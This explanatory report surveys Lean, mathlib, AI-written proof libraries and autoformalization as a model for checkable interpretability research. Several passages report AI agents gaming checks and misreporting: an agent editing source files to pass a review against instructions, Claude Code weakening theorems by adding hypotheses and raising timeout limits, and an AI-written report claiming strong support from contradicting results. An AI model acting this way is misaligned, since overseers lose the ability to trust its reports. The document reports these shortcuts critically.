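# Formal mathematics libraries as a model for interpretability research

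## What is a formal mathematics library, and why would interpretability want one?

A formal mathematics library is a collection of definitions, theorems and proofs written as computer code, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. The best-known one, mathlib, is written in Lean, a language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. Writing mathematics in such a language is called formalization, and AI systems now do it for very large results. For example, Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists Anthropic's announcement of a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem among the events of September 2026.

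Interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks, has nothing comparable. Whether it could have a library of checked explanations depends a good deal on what mathematicians got from theirs, which is easiest to see with a very small theorem.

### A proof that a computer can check

Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. With slightly different names and commands, the proof goes like this:

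```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem sum_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by rw [hx, hy, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The line beginning with `def` is the definition. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃` means "there exists", so a number a is even when there is some k with a = 2k. The name `IsEven` has no meaning beyond this definition, so the theorem would still be true if the property were called `Blob`.

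The statement runs from `theorem` to `:= by`. The theorem is named `sum_even` and is about two natural numbers, a and b. Its hypotheses are that a is even (`ha`) and that b is even (`hb`). Its conclusion, that a + b is even, comes after the last colon before `:=`.

Everything after `:= by` is the proof, which follows the usual argument on paper. Since a is even, `obtain` can extract from `ha` a number x and the fact `hx` that a = 2x. The next line does the same for b, with a number y. To show that a + b is even, the proof needs a number whose double is a + b. It uses x + y, which leaves the equation a + b = 2(x + y) to prove. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a by 2x and b by 2y, and multiplies out the right-hand side using a theorem called `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are now the same expression, which completes the proof. If the author had claimed `IsEven (a + b + 1)` instead,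 the same rewriting would have produced two different expressions, and Lean would have reported an error.

Lean lets people state a theorem before proving it. The Zuse Institute Berlin's beginner tutorial (ZIB, 2024) uses the same theorem and first puts the word `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and warns that the proof is missing. One person can therefore state exactly what needs proving and leave the proof to another person or a machine.

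Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` make proofs easier to write. Lean translates them into a proof term, an expression in a much simpler language, and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the system that accepts or rejects a finished proof. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the kernel checks proofs by type-checking, a more powerful version of the check that prevents multiplying a number by a word in an ordinary programming language. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, compare the proof term to a cryptographic certificate, because a small trusted program can check it mechanically however much guesswork went into finding it. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, and other programmers have written independent checkers in Rust and in Lean itself.

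The practical consequence goes by the name of the de Bruijn criterion. As *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write such a checker, explains, one can ignore bugs in whatever software searched for the proof and rely on the kernel alone. It makes no difference whether the proof came from a professor or from a language model that makes things up half the time. (The kernel compares a proof with its statement; it has no way to tell whether the statement is the one the author had in mind.)

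### What the library adds

A checker on its own would leave everybody starting from nothing. Even the little proof above cites `Nat.mul_add`, which somebody else had already proved.

Sharing theorems requires sharing definitions, which is harder. The textbook's `IsEven` is a teaching example, while mathlib uses `Even`, where `Even a` means that there is an r with a = r + r. The two definitions are equivalent for natural numbers, but someone whose problem mentions `Even` can't use a theorem about `IsEven` until somebody proves that equivalence. The same problem arose within mathlib. Its definition once used 2 × c, and after the switch to r + r, several proofs needed an extra step to convert between the two, according to the documentation reproduced in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*.

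The advantage of the newer definition of an even element, a = r + r, is that it needs only addition, so it makes sense in any system where one can add. Replacing addition with multiplication turns it into the definition of a square, a = r × r. Mathlib therefore contains one proof that the product of two squares is a square, and a tag above it makes Lean generate the matching theorem that the sum of two even elements is even. The proof that a quotient of two squares is a square then takes a single line, which rewrites a/b as a times the inverse of b and cites two earlier theorems, one on products and one on inverses.

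Repeating this process has produced a large library. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Lean* gives a count of about 283,000 theorems for 2026. A user can apply any of them without understanding the proof, because Lean checks that the hypotheses hold at the point of use. This removes what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. They can trust that a formal proof is correct regardless of who wrote it or where it appeared.

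### What an interpretability claim looks like

A neural network is a long calculation involving two kinds of numbers. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. A single unit, or neuron, in a simple network takes activations x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before it and computes

$$n(x) = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

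where the w's and b are weights and n(x) is the neuron's own activation. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone who holds the model can read off every one of them, and every activation too, without measurement error. What they cannot read off is what any of those numbers is for.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives conditions that would justify the claim that a certain neuron represents the colour blue. The neuron's activation is large and positive whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The last condition matters because a neuron could respond perfectly to "blue" even if nothing later in the network used its activation.

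Neurons are seldom this tidy. Many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so researchers have moved to a broader unit, the feature: a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network and φ is a list of the same length that gives the direction, the strength of the feature is roughly

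$$\varphi \cdot h = \varphi_1h_1 + \dots + \varphi_dh_d.$$

The blue neuron is the special case in which φ has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else.

Features and neurons describe what a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word position to another. Suppose a text contains the name "Tamsin Okafor", and "Tamsin" appears again a page later. One head has attached to each word a record of the word before it, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Tamsin". At the second "Tamsin", a later head, called an induction head, uses that record to locate "Okafor" and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

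The usual way to test such a story is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's computation to see what changes. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for a set of components S:

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}.$$

If a model completed 80% of repeated names correctly, and 20% after a researcher ablated the two heads, the score would be 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The test for sufficiency ablates everything except the circuit and measures how much of the performance remains. In both tests, the experimenter has to choose what to replace each ablated activation with. Zero, an average over many texts, and the value from another text are all reasonable choices.

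### Machine-workable fields

In this report, a field is machine-workable if its researchers state their claims in a shared, precise vocabulary, a program can check those claims, and later research can reuse them without establishing them again. The mathematics in mathlib meets all three conditions. `Even` means the same thing in every file, the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, and the theorem about quotients of squares is one line long because it uses two others. By contrast, a typical interpretability paper consists of prose, plots, and code that runs on one model.

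The blue neuron is defined much less precisely than `IsEven`, because it is unclear how large "large" is, which texts to test, and which concepts count as blue-related. Researchers make sensible choices about these questions, but the choices differ from paper to paper. Even the parts of the networks lack common names. *nnterp* (2025), a software interface for interpretability work, exists because each model architecture in the most widely used public collection follows its own naming conventions. The lack of a standard ablation method causes a bigger problem. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the methods for finding circuits, and numbers from different papers aren't comparable because each group's code has its own ablation method built in. This is worse than the mismatch between `IsEven` and `Even`, which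 a short proof resolves permanently, because no general formula converts a score obtained by zeroing activations into one obtained by averaging them.

There is now some direct evidence on automatic checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) presents an AI agent that reruns a project's code and compares the outcome with the written report. The agent checked 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. One AI-written project looked for the circuit that lets a model pick the right name in sentences like "Ana and Luis had lunch, and Luis gave the bill to". The correct circuit would retain close to 100% of the model's preference for "Ana". The proposed circuit retained −4.2%, which means that on its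 own it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the report still concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

The headline failure rates probably overstate the problems somewhat. A project failed a checklist item if any one of three runs of the agent failed it, and the reproducibility items include redundant code, which is untidy rather than false. The individual cases are harder to dismiss. The more telling difference from Lean is that the agent, though a useful reviewer, needs to be checked itself, while Lean's small kernel spares mathematicians that work. The agent agreed with human experts over 80% of the time and raised 51 issues they had missed, but it also missed 20 of the 87 they had found. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify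 a pass, against its instructions.

Results also become harder to reuse as a consequence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two credible-looking, peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Only a third paper showed that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. Until then, anyone building on either paper had no warning of the problem. Lan and colleagues want a system that records which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. Lean keeps such a record automatically because proofs cite theorems by name. Freer and Subramanian repeat an example from the mathematician Terence Tao. Someone who improves a constant in a bound from 12 to 11 changes that number in the code, and Lean then shows exactly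 which later lemmas need another look.

This matters more as AI systems take over parts of the research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent that designs and runs its own experiments on the components of a circuit and revises its hypotheses as it goes. The agent looked competitive when judged by how well its explanations agreed with those published by human researchers, but a closer look revealed serious problems with this test. One possible problem is that an agent may recall published work from its training data, as Bai and colleagues suspect the agent behind the −4.2% result may have done. The test also cannot be used on a network that nobody has explained yet, which is where an agent's help would be most useful.

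An AI system that writes Lean proofs can fail a thousand times with little harm, because the kernel rejects the failed proofs and later proofs can cite the one that succeeds. Interpretability has the advantage that a trained network is itself a mathematical object, made up of a finite list of weights and an exact rule for computing with them. At least some claims about it are therefore as definite as the claim that a + b is even, though "This neuron represents blue" is not yet one of them. If AI systems are to do much of the work of interpretability, they will need a way to build on one another's results and to tell the true ones from the false.

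## How was mathlib built, and how is it kept usable?

People tried to build shared libraries of computer-checked mathematics for fifty years before mathlib. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started the Automath project in 1967, and in the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to check an entire textbook on the construction of the real and complex numbers. Andrzej Trybulec began developing the Mizar system in Poland in 1973, and its users have kept a common library since 1989. In 1994 an anonymous group published the QED manifesto, which called for a single computer system containing all important mathematical knowledge in checked form, but nobody built it. Users of another proof assistant, Isabelle, opened their Archive of Formal Proofs in 2004. It works more like a journal, because each entry is a separate project with its own authors and often its own definitions.

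Both of the older collections are larger than mathlib. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.7 million lines of code in Mizar's library and 4.8 million in Isabelle's archive, although about half of the archive's articles are about particular algorithms. Mathlib had 1.9 million lines in August 2025, so size alone doesn't explain why people formalize so much current research with it.

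### Nine years of growth

Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib in 2017, when the mathematics that came with Lean moved into its own repository. The library reached 2 million lines on 28 October 2025, according to *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server. About 1.25 million of those lines were neither blank nor comments, according to a reply in the thread. By July 2026 the library had about 2.3 million lines. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured a version with 2,358,000 lines for a statistical comparison of Lean libraries.

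According to the latest counts, from Rothgang's August talk *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), those lines contain 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, and mathlib has 770 contributors and 28 maintainers, who decide what goes in. Lean generates many of the theorems and definitions automatically, such as the theorem about sums of even elements. Asher and Pellegrino excluded these and counted about 254,000 items written by people.

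Mathlib has grown at a steady rate. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noticed that the number of lines added each month was not rising, even though the number of contributors was. One possible explanation was that an old contributor stopped contributing for every new one who started.

### One definition of each thing

Mathlib is a single code base because, according to Rothgang, any part of mathematics might turn out to be useful in combination with any other, so all the parts have to be compatible. For the same reason, the community tries to choose one definition of each concept and make it as general as possible. For example, mathlib defines modules but has no separate definition of vector spaces. A module is like a vector space, except that dividing by its scalars may not be possible. Theorems about modules therefore also apply to vector spaces, without a second proof.

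Limits show how much work a good definition can save. In a calculus course, x can approach a number from both sides, from the left or from the right, or it can go to plus or minus infinity, and f(x) can behave in the same five ways. Limits also chain together, meaning that if f(x) approaches b as x approaches a, and g(y) approaches c as y approaches b, then g(f(x)) approaches c as x approaches a. The approaches to a, b and c could each be any of the five kinds, so a library with a separate definition for each combination would need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions of this theorem.

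Mathlib needs one, because it defines limits through filters, an idea that Henri Cartan introduced in 1937. A filter is a collection of sets that describes one kind of approach. The filter for "near a" contains every set that includes an interval (a − δ, a + δ) for some δ > 0, and the filter for "towards plus infinity" contains every set that includes all the numbers above some bound. (The general definition asks only that the collection contain the whole space, every larger set than one it already contains, and the overlap of any two of its sets.) A function f tends to the filter G along the filter F when

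$$S \in G \quad\text{implies}\quad f^{-1}(S) \in F,$$

where f⁻¹(S) is the set of all x for which f(x) lies in S. If F is "near a" and G is "near b", this is the usual definition with ε and δ: however small an interval around b one picks, f(x) stays inside it as long as x is close enough to a. (This version counts the point a itself. A slightly different filter leaves it out.)

The theorem about chaining now takes three steps. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. If S is in H, then g⁻¹(S) is in G, and so f⁻¹(g⁻¹(S)) is in F. That last set is the set of x for which g(f(x)) lies in S, which completes the proof. The argument works for any F, G and H, so it covers all 125 cases, as well as sequences and spaces that have no notion of distance. However, newcomers have to learn an unfamiliar definition of a concept they already know.

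Good definitions also let people change the library later. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Asher and Pellegrino point out that only a few files rely on this construction. The rest use general facts about the real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic and the absence of gaps, so someone could replace the construction without breaking them.

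### Review, linters and repairs

The kernel already guarantees that a new proof is correct, so mathlib's reviewers mostly look at other things, such as design. According to Baanen and colleagues, there are usually several ways to design a part of the library, and some are much easier to use than others. Anyone can comment on a proposed change, and any of 32 experienced reviewers can recommend it to the 28 maintainers, one of whom must approve it. About a third of the accepted changes had such a recommendation.

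A small example comes from *sloplib*, a long discussion on the chat server (Buzzard, 2026). An AI system had written a 30-line proof that, roughly, a polynomial of lower degree can exceed one of higher degree only within a limited range. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a mathlib maintainer, objected that the same holds for any two functions if one grows much faster than the other, so the contributor should have proved the general fact and deduced the one about polynomials from it. The AI system's proof was correct, but anyone with a similar problem about another kind of function would have had to start again.

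Programs called linters handle the more routine checks. In August 2025, mathlib had 26 of its own that inspect code as an author writes it, and others run on the finished library. Some enforce style, such as line length. Others catch mathematical issues. One warns about hypotheses that a proof never uses, which often means the theorem holds more generally than its author thought. A prototype flags subtraction of natural numbers because Lean rounds negative results up to zero (so 3 − 5 = 0), which beginners tend not to expect.

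Changes to a library this interconnected can break code in hundreds of other places. When maintainers rename a theorem, they keep the old name for several months with a warning that points to the new one. Bigger changes require rewriting code. Mathlib once had single definitions for many combinations of algebra and order, such as a group with a compatible ordering. The combinations multiplied as people added new kinds of each, and Lean had to search through them whenever it checked what properties a structure had. Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order, which cut the time for these searches by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. The biggest change was the move to Lean 4, which cannot run code written for Lean 3. A translation program did part of the work, and the community converted about a million lines in ten months, leaving more than 5,000 notes on places that needed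 another look.

Sometimes the first definition is the wrong one. According to Buzzard, schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, took three attempts to get right, and group cohomology took another three. The failed attempts were student projects in which Buzzard tried out a design and saw what went wrong. This is slow, but more thought at the start probably would not have avoided it, since the problems only appeared when people tried to prove things with the definitions.

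### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the formalization community to check a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved. The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, their new way of combining algebra with topology, and they needed it to bring the real numbers into the theory. Scholze was nearly certain the proof was correct, but it was very intricate, few people had gone through the details, and later authors were likely to cite the theorem without reading the proof.

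Johan Commelin led a group that took up the challenge in Lean. Mathlib had much of the algebra and topology they needed, and they wrote the rest, including the definitions of condensed mathematics. After about half a year they had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. Commelin also found a simpler replacement for one of the harder ingredients, and Scholze said the exchange had made it clearer to him why the proof worked.

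The Liquid Tensor Experiment showed that people could use mathlib to formalize research that specialists were still working to understand, although it took a team a year and a half. Before then, it was reasonable to suspect that formalization was only for old, settled theorems. Later projects were sometimes much faster. Rothgang lists Marton's conjecture, a result about sets of numbers with a lot of additive structure, whose proof Terence Tao and others formalized in three weeks in 2023, before submitting their paper to a journal.

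### Would a worse library do?

Human review takes time, and most reviewers are volunteers. In August 2025 about 1,500 proposed changes to mathlib were open. AI tools have probably made this worse, although the blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, could find no statistics on how much. Contributors must now disclose any use of AI and may not use it to write comments. Rothgang worries that even well-meant contributions can wear reviewers out when the contributor doesn't understand the code.

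The dispute reached a critical point in February 2026, when Buzzard started the "sloplib" discussion. He asked what exactly would go wrong if AI systems added whatever they could prove to a copy of mathlib and also maintained it. The proofs might be ten times too long, with pointless definitions and lemmas, but they would contain no `sorry`.

Buzzard asked because missing definitions were limiting what AI systems could attempt. They were solving problems posed by Paul Erdős, which can be stated with the definitions in mathlib. They couldn't attempt most questions in the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures in number theory, because nobody had written the necessary definitions. Buzzard guessed that Lean lacked about 1,000 definitions needed to state the main new theorems in every area of mathematics. Adding them would take at least several years at the usual pace, and perhaps several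 months with sloplib.

Many people told him what would go wrong. Joseph Myers suspected that excess length would multiply with each layer of a theory. If each layer is ten times as long as it should be, because its authors proved everything in too little generality and had to repeat it, a theory with n layers ends up 10ⁿ times too long. Alex Meiburg thought the trouble would start with definitions. An AI system might define something called `greatestTwinPrime` that has little to do with twin primes, and the next system would assume the name was accurate. The kernel would accept all of it, and a growing part of the library would not describe any meaningful mathematics.

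Others thought this problem would correct itself. Alex Kontorovich passed on an argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that AI systems could correct wrong definitions the way mathematicians do, by noticing when the expected theorems fail to follow. Tao pointed out that something like a sloplib already existed. His Equational Theories Project had settled 22 million questions about which algebraic laws imply which others, nearly all of them with automated provers and brute force, and only a handful of the proofs gave any human insight. The project is good evidence that masses of ugly proofs can be useful, but weaker evidence about ugly definitions, because people had fixed the 4,000 or so laws in advance.

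Two members of the community, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, had already drawn up rules for such a library, called "merely-true", in late 2025, but had not launched it. No human would review the contents, and any contribution from an approved account would be added automatically if it compiled without `sorry` or new axioms. Every time mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the organizers would delete all the files that no longer compiled, and anyone could repair and restore them. Floris van Doorn, a mathlib maintainer, called this the most ingenious rule because it would reward AI systems for writing proofs that last. The blogger thequantummilkman would rather replace the broken proofs with `sorry`, so that the statements remain and AI provers can try to prove them.

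Lean Pool, which Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher started in 2026, is stricter than that and much looser than mathlib. It collects complete formalizations of known results, by people or by AI, and accepts them once they pass a set of linters and a review by a language model. Its projects are mostly independent, so two may define the same thing differently. In July, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* page listed 129 projects and about 900,000 lines. Two months later, Ilin (2026) reported in *Lean Pool* that it had 211 projects and 3.2 million lines, more than mathlib has. Ilin is concerned that mathlib still grows only linearly and blames strict human review.

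Lean Pool's records also show what the deletion rule would have meant in practice. Of 143 projects in the pool at one upgrade of Lean, 100 failed to compile. At another it was 3 of 148, and at the most recent one 97 of 191. AI agents repaired them, so the pool kept what merely-true would have thrown out, at least for a while. Whether the language models are any good as reviewers is harder to say. They approved most submissions, and nobody has independently checked their verdicts. (Ilin wrote one page of the paper, and AI wrote nearly all of the rest, including these figures on upgrades.)

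Tau Ceti is the third attempt and the most ambitious. Its organizers, who include Lean FRO, want a single coherent library like mathlib, in which human experts decide what to formalize and AI systems write and review all the code. The AI reviewers follow human-written instructions, including to check for definitions that don't mean what they should and statements that are only vacuously true. By November 2026 the library had 6.5 million lines. Several people in the sloplib discussion had expected such a library to fail because of computing costs, but so far they appear to have been wrong.

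### What curation buys

Asher and Pellegrino provide some evidence on whether the AI-written libraries are worse. They compared four of them, including Tau Ceti, with mathlib and two smaller human-reviewed libraries. They counted inline claims, which are intermediate facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can cite them. The human-reviewed libraries had between 0.21 and 0.64 per theorem, and the AI-written ones had between 0.81 and 3.22. They also measured the share of definitions and theorems marked "private", which means that no other file can use them. This was 1–4% in the human-reviewed libraries and 14–37% in the AI-written ones.

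The first difference may have little to do with AI. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, about as many as Tau Ceti. People evidently write this way too when they only want to prove a particular theorem. But only 3.3% of the archive's items are private, so writing one-off proofs doesn't explain the second difference. Asher and Pellegrino haven't tested whether any of their measures track what maintainers mean by quality. Still, a library with a third of its contents private, as in the worst of the four, is plainly harder to build on.

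*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), a paper on formalizing physics, argues plausibly that AI is good at improving existing code, for instance by shortening a proof or pulling out a useful lemma, because it can do this by looking at a small piece and checking the result. AI remains noticeably weaker at designing a library, which requires judging how each piece will fit with everything else, including things nobody has written yet.

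The case for strict curation also rests partly on how AI formalization affects mathematicians. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes how the startup Math Inc used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A group of mathematicians had been working on this for years, but Math Inc took the credit for finishing first, with 200,000 lines that nobody could easily reuse. Somebody still has to turn the result into proper library material, which Kontorovich calls "canonization", but there is little credit left for doing so. Patrick Massot, a long-time mathlib contributor, fears that AI companies will turn the whole area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". He also objects to the premise of the sloplib discussion, because he thinks people do pure mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it together, and a machine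 that did it better would not help with that.

That last argument will not persuade people who mainly want to know which theorems are true, and they have a good case. A referee with 50 pages of appendix to check would welcome a correct formal proof, however ugly. For people with this goal, a library that accepts whatever compiles is a clear gain, as long as an expert has checked the definitions in the final statement. Buzzard thought this checking would be quick, but Chris Henson, who formalizes computer science, said it already took a lot of effort whenever AI had been involved.

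For now, mathematicians don't have to choose between strict and permissive libraries, because the permissive ones all build on mathlib. Lean Pool's projects use mathlib's definitions, and Tau Ceti's rules require it to always defer to mathlib's design decisions, which its organizers describe as the product of years of expert use. The growth of the AI-written libraries is therefore only weak evidence that review was unnecessary. It shows that AI can add millions of lines on top of well-designed definitions, but not how far AI would get with definitions of its own. That question is still open, and it is more pressing for fields that have no mathlib to start from.

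## How does AI turn written mathematics into checked code?

In autoformalization, an AI system formalizes ordinary mathematical text, such as a textbook chapter or a research paper. The first systems translated one statement at a time. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose language model could translate some competition problems into Isabelle's language after seeing a few examples. AI provers like AlphaProof later practised on such translations.

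Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method from the same year, dealt with proofs. A person or a language model drafted a proof in ordinary language, a model turned the draft into a formal sketch with gaps, and an automated prover tried to fill each gap. The method showed that an informal proof could guide a formal one, as Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) recount in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*. Current systems work in roughly the same way but on a much larger scale. Agents, AI systems that use tools such as a compiler over many steps, can repeat the cycle for weeks and work through whole books.

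### Planning the work

A long proof needs hundreds of definitions and lemmas, so someone has to decide what they are and which depend on which. Zhang and colleagues learned how much this matters when they formalized Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem that characterizes the three-dimensional sphere. They began in May 2026 by giving agents broad tasks, such as a chapter of a background book. Progress was slow, and the code was disappointing. In September they started again with 90 milestones taken from a detailed book on the proof by John Morgan and Gang Tian. Each milestone had a Lean statement and the definitions it required, and mathematicians reviewed these before or during the work on the proofs. Agents could then work on different milestones in parallel, and they finished in slightly more than two weeks. (The earlier months weren't wasted, since they had produced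 the sources and an outline of the proof.)

The Fermat project had a similar false start. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents at first lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each theorem on the platform is a fixed statement ending in `sorry`, and its proofs are separate files. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can submit a proof that relies on smaller unproved theorems, which other agents then work on.

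### Translating a statement

Consider the sentence "No positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2", which is Fermat's Last Theorem. A correct translation is:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Here `ℕ` is another way to write `Nat`. Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an easy mistake in translating the statement. If the translator leaves out the hypotheses that a, b and c are positive, the statement still compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake wastes time but does little other harm, because nobody can prove the false statement and a good prover will probably find the counterexample.

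A worse mistake comes from the word "any", which in English can mean "even one" or "every". Someone who reads it as "every" might write:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    ∃ n : ℕ, 2 < n ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Now the theorem only claims that for each a, b and c, the equation fails for at least one exponent. This is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so

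$$a^4 + b^4 < c\,a^3 + c\,b^3 = c^4.$$

The equation therefore fails for n = 3 or for n = 4. Lean would accept this short proof of a theorem named `fermat`, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it isn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives a real example of a mistranslation. The theorem is about the steady states of a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it assumes that certain functions are smooth. The Lean version used the expression `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`, which looks as if it means "smooth" but in mathlib means "analytic", a stronger condition. Neither Ilin nor the AI agent noticed the error in ten days of work. Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathlib maintainer, spotted it immediately after Ilin announced the result. The fix was easy, and it made the theorem stronger because the new version assumed less.

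### Proofs, errors and repairs

Before writing a proof, an agent searches mathlib and the project's own files for results it can cite. This reading takes up most of the computation. In Ilin's project, the agent read 254 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for every token it wrote.

The first draft usually contains many gaps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a few hours to turn the plasma proof into a file of over 1,000 lines with a `sorry` at each gap. It estimated that finishing would take "multiple months", but the work took nine more days.

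The agent then fills in the gaps and reads what Lean reports. Suppose that in the proof about even numbers, an agent had written `rw [hx, hy]` and forgotten `Nat.mul_add`. Lean would give the position of the error, the facts available there, and the equation that remained to be proved:

```lean
⊢ 2 * x + 2 * y = 2 * (x + y)
```

This nearly reveals the solution, because the equation is an instance of the rule for multiplying out brackets, and the agent only has to find that rule's name in the library.

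Sometimes the lemma itself is wrong. Ilin's agent sent 220 lemmas to Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, which proved 111 and disproved 28. Ilin thinks the disproofs were arguably more valuable, because they exposed problems such as missing hypotheses early. The plan can also be wrong. In one run of *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that formalized a result on a problem of Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham, most repairs fixed parts of the plan that were false or didn't match the paper being formalized. For example, one estimate reduced to 1 ≤ 0 in a case it allowed.

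Agents also take shortcuts. Claude Code tended to add difficult lemmas to the main theorem as hypotheses. The code compiled and the number of gaps stayed low, but the theorem got weaker each time. By the fourth day it had 42 hypotheses, and Ilin had to tell the agent repeatedly to prove them. The final version has 12. Ilin and Nugent (2026) describe another shortcut in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. Lean stops checking a proof that takes too long, and their agent kept raising the limit, at one point to 64 times the default. After they insisted on the default, the number of gaps rose from 3 to 24, and the agent closed them partly by splitting long proofs into smaller lemmas.

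The last step is an audit. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. If mathlib already contains the statement, as it does for Fermat's Last Theorem, a program called Comparator can confirm that the proved statement matches it. Otherwise people have to read the statement and its definitions. The mathematicians on the Poincaré project first compared the statement as written with the book, then inspected Lean's expanded version for assumptions left implicit in the code. For people who don't read Lean, Prove2Me has a separate agent translate the code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original.

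### What it costs

Two of the five projects below were fairly small: Ilin's, and Ilin and Nugent's formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a textbook result in algebraic geometry. The repository for both, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* (2026), gives their costs at API prices, which are charged per token, but the mathematicians used $200-a-month subscriptions.

The Erdős unit-distance counterexample is much larger. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard describes what followed.

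| Result | Lines of Lean | Time | AI cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma equilibrium | 10,445 | 10 days | about $6,300 at API prices | *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* |
| Grothendieck vanishing | 5,061 | 35 days | about $15,000 at API prices | *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* |
| Unit-distance counterexample | 1.2 million | 3 weeks | not given | Xena |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | about 6 billion output tokens | Anthropic |
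| Poincaré conjecture | 3.2 million | just over 2 weeks, after months of preparation | about $25,000, including servers | Zhang and colleagues |

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) estimates from interviews that an experienced person writes 150–250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate, formalizing the plasma theorem would have taken one person two or three months of full-time work. This somewhat overstates the AI systems' advantage, because their code tends to be longer than necessary.

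The 35 days for Grothendieck vanishing overstate how long the proof took. The agent had a complete proof after nine active days. Nugent and Ilin spent the rest of the time on an expert review and on getting agents to respond to it.

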